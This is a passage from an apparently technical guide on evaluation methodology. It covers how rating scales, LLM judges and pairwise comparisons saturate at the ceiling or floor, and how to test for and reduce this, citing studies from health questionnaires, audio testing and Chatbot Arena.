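Developers can also use severity in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Minor violations get an intermediate safety score and severe ones get 0. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. The two models differ in many other ways, but unsafe answers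 also became less severe in a controlled comparison where only the safety training differed. In that comparison, the pass/fail safety rate got slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild.

This reward still has a floor. A severe violation, a catastrophic one, and a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0 all get 0. But a refusal that suggests safe alternatives earns some credit for helpfulness, so the policy usually has a better option than breaking the rules, just as it could stop for a smaller penalty in the database example.

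Severity scales are only useful if the grader can apply them. Hu and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 to grade the same responses, and both did poorly. Of 329 grading errors analyzed, 233 were safe text graded as harmful, 76 were harmful text graded as safe, and only 20 were harmful text given the wrong severity level. The graders mostly failed to tell whether text was harmful at all, often because a response discussed something harmful to explain it or warn about it.

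*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scorers can pick the safer of two responses. Two existing safety classifiers were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' own reward model was right 66% of the time without special training on severity and 77% with it. Training seems to improve this ability, although the trained model still put many pairs in the wrong order.

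Severe failures also become rare as a model improves, so even a good scorer may seldom see one. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained a small model to complete the words "This man is a" without swearing. Standard methods quickly made bad completions less likely, but then made little more progress. A method that searched for bad completions made them much rarer still. The average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the improvement.

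### Users who stop giving feedback

Some failures produce no rating. Suppose a product serves 900 of its 1,000 users well and 100 badly, and 20% of the satisfied users leave a rating but only 5% of the unhappy ones do. The developer receives 180 good ratings and 5 bad ones, so 2.7% of the ratings are bad even though the product failed 10% of its users. If it instead failed 200 of the 1,000 users, the share of bad ratings would rise to only 5.9%.

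Users who leave for good distort the ratings further. If half of the 100 unhappy users quit, the share of badly served users would fall from 10% to 5.3%, and ratings would improve even though the product hadn't changed.

It is unclear how large this effect is in AI products. It could even run the other way, because an angry user may be more likely to press thumbs-down than a contented one is to press thumbs-up. Ratings alone can't settle the question, so a developer would also need to know how many users came back and to survey some of those who didn't.

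## How to test whether feedback has stopped registering differences

A developer can first check existing ratings for saturation by counting how many fall at each end of the scale and how often responses to the same prompt tie. These counts can suggest saturation, but they can't show whether the tied responses differed in quality. To find that out, the developer has to give raters outputs whose quality ranking is already known, and ask them again about pairs they rated as ties.

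### The share of ratings at each end

Researchers who validate health questionnaires often report a ceiling effect when more than 15% of people get the best possible score, and a floor effect when more than 15% get the worst. The 15% threshold goes back to McHorney and Tarlov in 1995. Their paper *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice* compared five questionnaires that doctors might use to monitor patients. A questionnaire met their standard if 1% to 15% of people scored at an end of the scale, and failed if more did. They gave no reason for choosing 15%.

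Ceilings were much more common than floors. On the Nottingham Health Profile, between 48% and 78% of people in community studies got a perfect score, depending on the aspect of health. McHorney and Tarlov say the ceilings occur because the questionnaires mostly treat health as the absence of limitations. A rubric that only deducts points for errors has the same weakness, because every answer without an error gets full marks.

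Other researchers use different cutoffs. Fisher's *Rating Scale Instrument Quality Criteria* rates an instrument as poor if more than 5% of people get an extreme score. *Reliability and validity of the Arabic version of the Early Onset Scoliosis* questionnaire accepts up to 30%, and *The Swedish RAND-36* uses 15% for scores that combine several questions but 50% for single questions. In *Does Our Instrument Include the Right Response Options?* (2025), Ayasse and Bocell simulated 500 patients to see when a ceiling seriously distorts total scores. The share of answers in the top category was not enough to tell, because the number of response categories and the number of questions with skewed answers also mattered.

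The difference between single questions and totals matters for AI feedback because a rater often gives an output only one mark. In *The Modified painDETECT Questionnaire for Patients with Hip or Knee Osteoarthritis*, none of the 278 patients had the highest or lowest possible total, but between 19% and 67% chose the lowest answer on each of the seven questions. Few people are at the end of the scale on every question, so a rule that suits totals will flag almost any single rating. In the earlier 1 to 5 example, the share of 5s passes 15% when mean quality is only about 0.46, where the mean rating is still 98% as sensitive to improvement as in the middle of the scale.

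The 15% rule can also miss a ceiling. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* reports that 10.3% of patients had the maximum satisfaction score of 75 on a questionnaire about anti-clotting treatment, which is within the limit. But 43.1% scored above 69, too close to the maximum for the questionnaire to detect an improvement in any one of them. A model judge that scores from 0 to 100 and puts every good answer between 85 and 95 would also pass, because it never gives 100.

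It is therefore better to plot all the scores, see where they pile up and count how many different values the rater uses. Each rater needs a separate plot. MATILDA's *Floor and ceiling effects*, a page from Utrecht University, shows a dataset in which some people's scores bunch at the floor and others' at the ceiling. Likewise, if a lenient annotator gives mostly 5s and a strict one mostly 1s, their combined ratings look well spread even though neither annotator distinguishes between many answers.

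Agreement between raters is hard to interpret near the ceiling. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* reports that Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, fell toward zero on reference answers even though the judges mostly gave the same scores. To see why, suppose two raters each give 95% of answers a 5 and the rest a 4, but never give a 4 to the same answer. They agree on 90% of answers. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so the two-rater version of kappa is slightly below zero. Raters can therefore get a low kappa without being careless, and their 90% agreement isn't proof that they can tell good answers apart.

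### Ties and spread within each prompt

When a developer picks the best of several responses or trains on rollout groups, the scores have to distinguish between responses to the same prompt. Statistics for a whole dataset can look good even when the scores fail to do this. Some prompts get better answers than others from every model, so a judge can correlate fairly well with human ratings just by scoring responses to those prompts higher.

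Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on model responses. Each prompt had four responses, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores included in the data.

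Across all responses, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from both sets, which left only the differences between responses to the same prompt, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so the overall correlation mostly reflected agreement on differences between prompts.

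To measure what this costs in practice, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain a developer would capture by always choosing the response with the judge's highest score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Q is the average reference score of the responses chosen by the judge, at random, or with perfect knowledge. Suppose four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect choice scores 0.90, so a judge whose choices average 0.82 recovers about half of the possible gain. Choosing by GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0% of the gain and found the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% by guessing.

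The main reason was that the judge gave the same score to about 67% of the pairs of responses to a prompt, while the reference scores tied only 16.1% of pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the judge's top score, and the choice between them was random. Landesberg attributes the ties to the judge using only about 20 different values. But a judge that used 20 values equally often, and scored each response independently, would tie only 5% of pairs, so the scores for each prompt must have bunched on a few of those values.

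A small pilot came closer to training conditions because all four responses to each prompt came from the same model. The overall correlation was much higher, at 0.70, but the judge (GPT-4.1-mini) tied 69.4% of pairs and recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain. A developer who checked only the correlation would have missed this problem, although the 2.2% figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

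Landesberg estimates that recovering half the possible gain in the main dataset would take a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42. Some judges exceed that, such as GPT-5.2, which reached 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain on a sample of 500 prompts. Developers should therefore report the within-prompt correlation, the tie rate and the recovery for the judge they plan to use. Measuring the correlation and the recovery requires reference scores, as does determining how many of the ties are real.

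### Planting differences

A *known-difference test* gives raters outputs that the developer has already ranked by quality. The developer can take a good answer and make progressively worse versions, for example one with a wrong figure, one that also omits a step, and one that also reaches the wrong conclusion. An expert should confirm the order. The versions should also be similar in length and style, because raters may otherwise get the order right by judging those instead of quality.

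To test for a ceiling, the developer should start with answers that already get top marks and make both improved and worsened versions of them. For example, an expert might correct a subtle error in an answer that raters gave a 5, and the developer would then check whether the raters prefer the corrected version. To test for a floor, the developer can repair part of a failed answer, or add a dangerous instruction to one that was merely useless.

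Gross defects make the test too easy. Landesberg's data included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Including these responses raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the other four. When the judge gave two responses different scores, it ordered them correctly 98.2% of the time if one was the unhelpful response, but only 67.6% if neither was. With human raters, gross defects can also cause the range effect described earlier, so it is better to scatter a few planted answers among many ordinary ones.

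The developer can then plot how often the better version gets the higher rating, counting a tie as half, against the size of the planted difference. A rater who can't detect the difference scores 50%. Answers that started out poor, average and excellent should each have their own curve.

The 1 to 5 example shows what a ceiling looks like on this plot. In the middle of the scale, an improvement of half a unit moves an answer past a cut point about half the time, so the better version wins about half the pairs, ties the rest, and scores about 75%. Above a quality of 1.5 there are no more cut points, so every pair ties and the score is 50%. If the score is above 50% for average answers but stays near 50% for excellent ones, the feedback has a ceiling. If it is near 50% at every starting quality, the raters are probably not assessing that kind of defect at all. If it falls below 50%, the raters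 are biased toward the worse version.

This test needs few pairs when the effect is large. If every pair gets a winner, about 30 pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true detection rate of 75% from guessing. A rate of 60% requires about 195 pairs.

An easier but less precise test is to give the raters more varied material and see whether their scores spread out. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, the average score from one judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, fell from 4.42 out of 5 on reference answers to 3.35 on real system outputs, and the standard deviation rose from 0.61 to 1.03.

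A wider spread could also be noise, so the scores also need to be checked to see whether they rise with quality. The researchers compared the judges' scores with human ratings of more than 12,000 machine translations and found correlations between 0.22 and 0.46 for every combination of judge and prompt, so the judges were picking up some real differences in quality. The researchers would have had to plant small defects in the references to find out whether the judges could tell two excellent translations apart.

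### Asking again about tied pairs

When raters give two different outputs the same score, they may not have noticed the difference, or the scale may not have let them record it. The developer can find out more by showing the raters both outputs side by side and asking which is better.

Landesberg did this with 7,000 pairs of responses. GPT-5 scored each response separately and also compared the two in each pair directly, with ties allowed.

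| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct choices, counting an unresolved tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain recovered | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The most informative cases are the 3,662 pairs that the judge scored equally but that had different reference scores. When the judge compared the two responses directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% when the quality gap was small to 94.1% when it was large. The judge could detect most of these differences, although its separate scores did not show them.

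The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. The choice was also between two responses, which is easier than finding the best of four.

Landesberg tested whether coarse scores were the problem by rounding the judge's scores to 20 levels on 3,741 prompts with four responses each. The tie rate went from 65.1% to 65.2%, and the recovery stayed at 20.7%. Landesberg concludes that coarse scoring does not fully explain the results. This test is weak evidence, however, because the judge was already using only about 20 values, so rounding could remove little detail.

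In a simulation from the same paper that held the judge's noise constant, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with 5 levels. Going from continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery by less than 3 percentage points, far too little to explain a recovery of 21%.

Breaking ties doesn't guarantee better choices. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score each response five times and averaged the scores. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the judge's choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

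Direct comparison may work better partly because a judge who sees two answers side by side can more easily notice that one includes a step the other leaves out. A developer can test this by showing both answers together but still asking for a separate score for each. If the ties disappear, seeing the answers together helped. If the ties remain but the judge can say which answer is better, the scale is more likely the problem.

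When a developer does not know which of two tied outputs is better, they can ask the rater to choose twice, swapping the order of the outputs the second time. A rater who is guessing will pick the same output both times about half the time, while a rater who perceives a difference will do so more often. But that difference could be in length or tone, so the developer also needs some planted pairs to interpret the answers.

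| Rater's choices in direct comparisons | Likely reason for the tie | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the better output | The scale, or seeing one output at a time | Change the question |
| Random, although the outputs differ in quality | The rater can't perceive the difference | Provide more time, tools or expertise |
| Usually the worse output | The scale was hiding a bias | Fix the bias before making the scale finer |
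| Random, and the true order is unknown | Possibly real equality | Test the rater on planted pairs |

Direct comparison may not be the best way to choose between responses, even if it reveals differences that scores had hidden. Landesberg found that comparing four responses in pairs, which takes six comparisons, worked less well than scoring each response separately. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the possible gain with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6%, respectively. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

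These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% on the main dataset that the 40 prompts can't be typical of that dataset. In an exploratory analysis of the 3,741 prompts, recovery was instead higher for comparisons (51.3%) than for scores (20.7%), but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. The results conflict, so a developer choosing among four responses should test both methods on sets of four.

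### How many ratings a comparison needs

Evaluators often conclude that two systems are equally good because their average ratings don't differ significantly. Near the ceiling, that conclusion may only mean that they collected too few ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the approximate number of ratings per system is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{d^2}$$

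where d is the true difference between the mean ratings, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two systems' ratings. The table shows how this produces the figures given earlier for the 1 to 5 example.

| Change in mean quality | Difference in mean rating | Standard deviations | Ratings per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.93 | 1.01 and 0.92 | 17 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.067 | 0.29 and 0.083 | 155 |
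| 4 to 5 | 0.0062 | 0.083 and 0.016 | 1,450 |

The formula assumes average ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation at the extremes. At a mean quality of 4, only 0.6% of ratings are below 5. If an evaluator collects 100 ratings, there is a 54% chance that all of them are 5s. The measured standard deviation is then zero, and a confidence interval based on it has no width.

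Even with 1,450 ratings per system, comparing a system of quality 4 with one of quality 5 depends on about nine ratings below 5 for the weaker system and usually none for the stronger one. An exact test on those counts has roughly 80% power, so the estimate happens to be about right here. Šimkovic and Träuble found in simulations that rank-based tests generally performed best for scores with only a few possible values.

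The formula also assumes that the ratings are independent. Ratings of responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, so they add less information than the same number spread over different prompts. Landesberg allowed for this by resampling whole prompts, rather than single responses, when estimating uncertainty. An evaluator who collects many ratings per prompt, or many from each rater, will need more ratings than the number in the table.

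## Asking people questions that leave room at both ends

Evaluators can get around a ceiling by collecting more ratings, but changing the question often takes less work. In the 1 to 5 example, the rater gives a 5 to every output with quality above 1.5, so an evaluator needs about 155 ratings per system to detect an improvement in mean quality from 3 to 4. If the scale gains two levels at the top, with a 6 for outputs above 2.5 and a 7 for outputs above 3.5, the evaluator needs only about 20 ratings per system. Splitting the 2, 3 and 4 categories in half would also add levels, but the evaluator would need about 175 ratings per system because the top mark would still start at 1.5.

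### More levels, or a slider

The EQ-5D is a widely used health questionnaire with one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, the EQ-5D-3L, offers three answers: no problems, some problems and extreme problems. Many people reported no problems on every question, so the developers made a five-level version, the EQ-5D-5L, which adds a level on each side of the middle one.

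*Administration-order effects in head-to-head comparisons* (Cheng and Li, 2026) compared the two versions in a British survey that randomized which one people answered first. The table also includes figures from *Population norms for the EQ-5D-3L and EQ-5D-5L in Peninsular Malaysia* and figures for patients with a chronic skin disease from *The measurement performance of the EQ-5D-5L versus EQ-5D-3L*.

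| Share reporting no problems on any question | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in Great Britain | 52.1% | 35.4% |
| British adults with a long-standing illness | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| Peninsular Malaysia | 68.5% | 44.4% |
| Patients with hidradenitis suppurativa | 16.0% | 14.6% |

The extra levels help because someone with slight pain no longer has to choose between "no problems" and "some problems". In the British survey, 22% of people who reported no pain on the three-level version had reported at least slight pain on the five-level version earlier in the same interview.

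Extra answer levels help less when fewer people are at the ceiling. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, the five-level version lowered the share reporting full health by 20 percentage points among people aged 16 to 24, but by only 6 points among those aged 75 and over. Among the skin disease patients, the share reporting no anxiety or depression rose by 5 points. However, the five-level version recorded more patients in very severe health. Ten patients had an overall health value below zero, compared with one on the old version, although part of this difference may come from how the two versions calculate the value.

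Raters who are used to a coarse scale may keep using a finer one in the old way. When people in the British survey answered the five-level version late in the interview, 37.9% of those who hadn't seen the three-level version reported full health, compared with 50.7% of those who had answered it first. Among people who answered the three-level version first, the two versions differed by only 1.3 points, compared with 16.7 points between groups that each started with a different version. A developer who tests a new scale on annotators who used the old one could wrongly conclude that the change makes no difference. Randomly assigning new annotators to the old or new scale is a better test.

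A slider from 0 to 100 offers many more levels, but the rater has to decide what 83 means. If 100 still means "no complaints", the slider has the same ceiling as before. A very fine scale may also overwhelm people and make their answers less consistent, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) warn in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*.

### Labels for the crowded end

In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2018) tested whether verbal labels could slow rating inflation in the freelance market that Filippas and colleagues had studied. For 90 days, the platform added an optional, private question to the form that clients filled in after a job. Some clients rated the freelancer from 0 to 5. Others answered the same question with one of six labels: "Terrible", "Mediocre", "Good", "Great", "Phenomenal" or "Best possible freelancer!" Another group compared the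 freelancer with others they had hired, on a scale from "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired".

On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were 5s, while on the scales with labels, at most 35.8% of answers were the top one. Telling clients that their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score barely changed the average, so the labels mattered much more than the reassurance. Garg and Johari suggest that clients can give a mediocre freelancer 5 stars without feeling dishonest, because 5 stars has come to mean "acceptable", but find it harder to call the same person the best they have ever hired.

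The top label also predicted rehiring better than a 5 did. Clients who called someone the best freelancer they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to rehire that person during the test, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a 5. Clients who gave less than a 5 almost never rehired the freelancer, whereas with labels the chance of rehiring fell more gradually from one level to the next.

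Garg and Johari also estimated how quickly each scale would rank freelancers correctly. In their model, ranking errors shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−rk), where k is the number of ratings per freelancer. The rate r depends on the two neighbouring levels of quality that the scale separates least well. Every scale with labels had a higher r than the numeric scale. Changing the number of points for each answer also helped, but less than changing the labels. This comparison probably favours labels, because they estimated a freelancer's quality from ratings by the other groups, most of which used labels. The rehiring data are more independent evidence.

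Designers must translate labels, and people in different cultures may understand them differently. Ratings may also inflate again. The averages did not rise noticeably over the 90 days, but the most active clients became more generous, at a rate that would add about a point after 100 ratings, and annotators often give far more than that. A label such as "the best answer I've seen" also becomes harder to earn as models improve, so a stable average could hide progress.

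Garg and Johari's scales had three positive levels and two negative ones, which left raters fewer ways to distinguish among bad work. When many ratings fall at the bottom of a scale, a designer can do the reverse and use several labels for failures, such as "useless but harmless", "wrong and costly to fix" and "could injure someone".

### Reference examples and hidden anchors

Audio engineers use different listening tests for the two ends of the quality range. One test, for nearly perfect recordings, does not distinguish well between systems near the bottom of its scale. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards, therefore recommends another test, MUSHRA, for lower-quality audio and gives the rules in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015).

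A listener can switch freely between the original recording, labelled as the reference, and several unlabelled versions. These include the outputs of the systems under test, a hidden copy of the reference, and two anchors, which are copies with the higher frequencies removed. The listener rates every version from 0 to 100. The reference and anchors show listeners what good and bad sound like, which makes different listeners more likely to use the scale in the same way.

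Hidden copies also let researchers check the listeners. Researchers exclude anyone who rates the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of items, or who rates the better anchor above 90 that often. ITU warns that the results may be invalid if most conditions score between 80 and 100. It also requires researchers who find no difference between systems to show that their test was sensitive enough to find one.

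A reference can become a ceiling once systems are as good as it is. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) studied synthetic speech in Hindi and Tamil, with 492 listeners in total. In the Tamil test, the best system scored 71.4 and the human reference recording scored 85.2. But when listeners compared the two without knowing which was which, they slightly preferred the system. Varadhan and colleagues think listeners had marked speech down for differing from the reference, even when it was just as good. When they stopped labelling the reference, the system scored 76.6 and the recording 78.7.

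Anchors can fail too. In the Hindi test, the standard anchor, a muffled recording of a person, scored 70.8, higher than all three synthetic voices, because it still sounded human. An anchor should have the same kinds of defects as the systems being tested. For a language model, that could mean a fluent answer with a known factual error rather than one full of spelling mistakes.

A rater who sees a reference answer may penalize a better answer that takes another approach. Reference answers work best when there are few good ways to answer, as in translation, and less well for stories or advice.

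### Choosing the better output

Pairwise comparison has no top mark for good outputs to reach. Suppose a rater in the 1 to 5 example can always tell which of two outputs is better. When two systems' mean qualities differ by 1, the better system wins 76% of comparisons, whether the means are 0 and 1 or 4 and 5, so the evaluator needs about 30 comparisons to detect the difference. With ratings, detecting the step from 4 to 5 takes about 1,450 ratings per system. Real raters find some good answers hard to tell apart, so the advantage of comparison will usually be smaller.

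*JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people to judge outputs made to differ in quality. The correlation between the intended ranking and the people's ranking was 0.908 when they compared outputs and 0.150 when they scored them with a rubric. The gap was smaller on a measure based on win rates, with 0.669 for comparison and 0.542 for rubric scoring. The researchers saw no general ceiling effect in the human scores, so comparison seems to help for reasons besides avoiding ceilings.

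People also agree more when they compare items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the artistic quality of images, and comparisons produced higher average agreement than scores on all five dimensions. The gain was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour. The researchers suggest that comparison helps most when the scoring criteria are vague. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparisons were slightly faster and more reliable than 1 to 5 ratings. Participants said they often had to reread a caption to decide on a number.

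Comparisons may not always produce a better ranking than ratings do. The annual WMT machine translation competition ranked systems by comparisons until 2016, when its organizers also tried ratings from 0 to 100. The two methods ranked the systems similarly. Because ratings also measured absolute quality, the organizers adopted them the following year.

Comparing systems in pairs takes much more work as their number grows, because 10 systems form 45 pairs and 50 form 1,225. *Best-worst scaling* gets more information from each question. An annotator sees four items and picks the best and the worst. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains, these two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs and leave the two middle items unordered. An item's score is the share of times annotators chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst, so scores run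 from −1 to 1.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad used both best-worst scaling and a rating scale to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. With the same total number of annotations, best-worst scaling was significantly more reliable, and its advantage was larger with about five or fewer annotations per term. More recently, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 best-worst questions to measure how intensely a model praises its user.

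Those items were words, phrases and single sentences. Reading four long answers and remembering them all is much harder, so best-worst scaling is less suitable for long outputs.

Best-worst scaling can also have a ceiling. Researchers have found that twice as many questions as items is enough for reliable scores, which puts each item in about eight questions with about 24 other items. An item that is better than 99% of the rest has a 79% chance of being better than all 24 and getting a perfect score of 1, even from a judge who makes no mistakes. The best items may never appear in the same question, so several can tie at 1. A second round with only the highest-scoring items would separate them.

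### What comparisons leave out

A comparison doesn't measure how good either output is. If every answer from two systems got worse by the same amount, the win rate could stay the same. A 60% win rate could mean that a new version gives slightly better medical advice than an excellent old one, or that it gives dangerous advice slightly less often.

A "both bad" option shows that neither answer was good enough, but not which one was closer. It is better to have the rater first pick the better answer, then say whether both answers, only the better one, or neither is good enough to use. The first judgment keeps the ranking and the second measures absolute quality. The standard for "good enough" can still change over time, so the developer should have some old pairs rated again to check whether it has.

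Win rates also count every win equally. Suppose a new model gives slightly better answers on 90% of questions and dangerously wrong ones on the other 10%. It wins 90% of comparisons, although few people would want to use it. Asking raters to mark serious failures separately would reveal the problem.

Comparisons of nearly equal systems still take many judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level:

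$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is how far the true win rate, leaving out ties, is from 50%.

| True win rate without ties | Judgments needed, not counting ties |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

Ties raise the cost. If 35% of votes are ties, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,600 votes.

Lee looked at 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena that each had at least 200 non-tied judgments. In half of the pairs, one model won at least 82% of the time, so about 26 judgments would have been enough to detect a difference. But six pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and these typically needed about 500 judgments. Finding no significant difference after 200 judgments would therefore be poor evidence that two models are equal.

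Choosing prompts more cleverly may not help much. Lee proves that when a difference is spread thinly over many kinds of prompts, no way of dividing the judgments among them does much better than sampling them in their normal proportions. Curated questions can help if they bring out a consistent difference. Preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions, than in the arena. But a curated set covers less of what users ask.

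Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the number needed, but the estimate will be rough. With 50 judgments and a 56% win rate, the formula gives about 730 judgments, but the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. The pilot can detect a large difference but can't distinguish a small one from none.

### Counting and grading errors

Professional translators often evaluate machine translation by marking each error and its severity, under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A formula then turns the marks into a score. For example, if a minor error takes off 1 point and a major one takes off 5, a translation with two minor errors loses 2 points, one with six major errors loses 30, and one with twelve major errors loses 60. On a 1 to 5 scale, the last two might both get a 1.

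Scoring translations by marking their errors leaves a lot of room at the floor and little at the ceiling, because all translations without errors get the same score, however elegant they are. Long answers also have more opportunities for errors than short ones, and annotators need time and expertise to find the errors. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) describes a method in which annotators mark errors in two translations side by side, which may help them notice errors that only one translation contains.

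Varadhan and colleagues reduced the ceiling effect by having listeners rate liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100 after counting mispronunciations, unnatural pauses, skipped words and other errors. A formula combined the counts and ratings into one score. The standard deviation fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil compared with ordinary MUSHRA.

A smaller spread is an improvement only if the differences between systems remain, since a saturated scale also has a small spread. In Tamil, the gap between the best system, StyleTTS2, and FastSpeech2 was 6.4 points before and 6.5 after, while the spread fell by more than half. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting that gap would take less than a fifth as many ratings. In Hindi, the gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 3.5 points to 2.9, but detecting it would still take only about 40% as many. The scores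 also rose, to 88.8 for the best Tamil system and 94.6 for the human recording, which leaves less room for future systems to score higher.

### Asking for a probability

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, show that averaging Likert ratings can reverse people's true preferences. Suppose an annotator judges quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number to give a rating. Then, for each system,

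$$\text{mean rating} = \text{mean quality} + \text{mean amount added by rounding}$$

If rounding adds more to the worse system's rating than to the better system's, and the extra is larger than the true difference in quality, the worse system gets the higher rating.

Near the ceiling, rounding up can reverse a ranking even when the true difference is large. Suppose 90% of system A's answers are perfect, with a quality of 5.0, and the rest have a quality of 3.9. Its mean quality is 4.89, and its mean rating is 4.90. System B's answers all have a quality of 4.1, which rounds up to 5, so its mean rating is 5.00. The annotator likes A's answers much more on average, but B gets the higher mean rating. Collecting more ratings would only make the wrong result more certain. Because rounding adds less than one point, it can only reverse a ranking when the true difference is below one point.

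The proof generously assumes that the gaps between categories are equal. Annotators may see a larger gap between 1 and 2 than between 2 and 3, in which case averaging has no clear meaning. They may also use different parts of the scale, such as 0 to 10 for one annotator and 90 to 100 for another, and averaging then gives more weight to whoever spreads their scores more. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale with examples of the best and worst possible outputs, but only for tasks where the best outputs are few and well defined.

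*System-level probabilistic assessment* (SPA) is a proposed method for comparing two systems on open-ended tasks. Each annotator reads several outputs from two systems, then estimates the percentage chance that one system is better than the other. The researchers average the estimates and test whether the average differs from 50%. Each annotator decides how to weigh an occasional terrible output against many good ones, so the researchers don't need a formula for it.

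Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested SPA on four sizes of GPT-3, a model from 2020. From smallest to largest, these were Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Ninety annotators each read five stories from each size and five by human writers, without knowing who wrote what. Based on earlier research, the researchers expected people to prefer each size to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to Ada's, and to have no preference between human stories and Davinci's.

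| Comparison | Expected | Average stated chance that the first is better | Difference in mean 1 to 5 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and human | Human better | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63.0% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 57.5% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Human and Davinci | No preference | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

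SPA recovered all five expected results, and the ratings recovered two. The ratings also put Davinci significantly above the human writers.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the ratings, because annotators based their probabilities on five stories from each writer but rated only the first. Differences between single stories may have hidden the differences between writers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the test of the ratings had ample statistical power for the differences they observed, but if so, those differences should have been significant. The experiment shows that SPA can detect differences between systems, but it doesn't show that Likert ratings of all five stories would have missed them.

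SPA saturates when systems differ widely in quality, because a probability measures how sure an annotator is that one system is better, not how much better it is. If one system is moderately better than another, or vastly better, an annotator may be 100% sure in both cases. SPA also ranks systems rather than single answers, which makes it more useful for choosing a model than for training one.

Some people are bad at estimating probabilities. In a second experiment, with images, each annotator estimated both the chance that system X was better and the chance that Y was. The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%. This and other checks left only 29 of 60 annotators. People who saw just one image from each system were also surprisingly confident, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing at least four.

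### The case for pass/fail

Some practitioners would replace rating scales with pass/fail labels. AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings?* (2025) argues that annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and that they often choose middle values to avoid a hard decision. Pass/fail labels force a decision and take less time. According to the guide, detecting a difference also takes more data with a 1 to 5 scale than with pass/fail labels.

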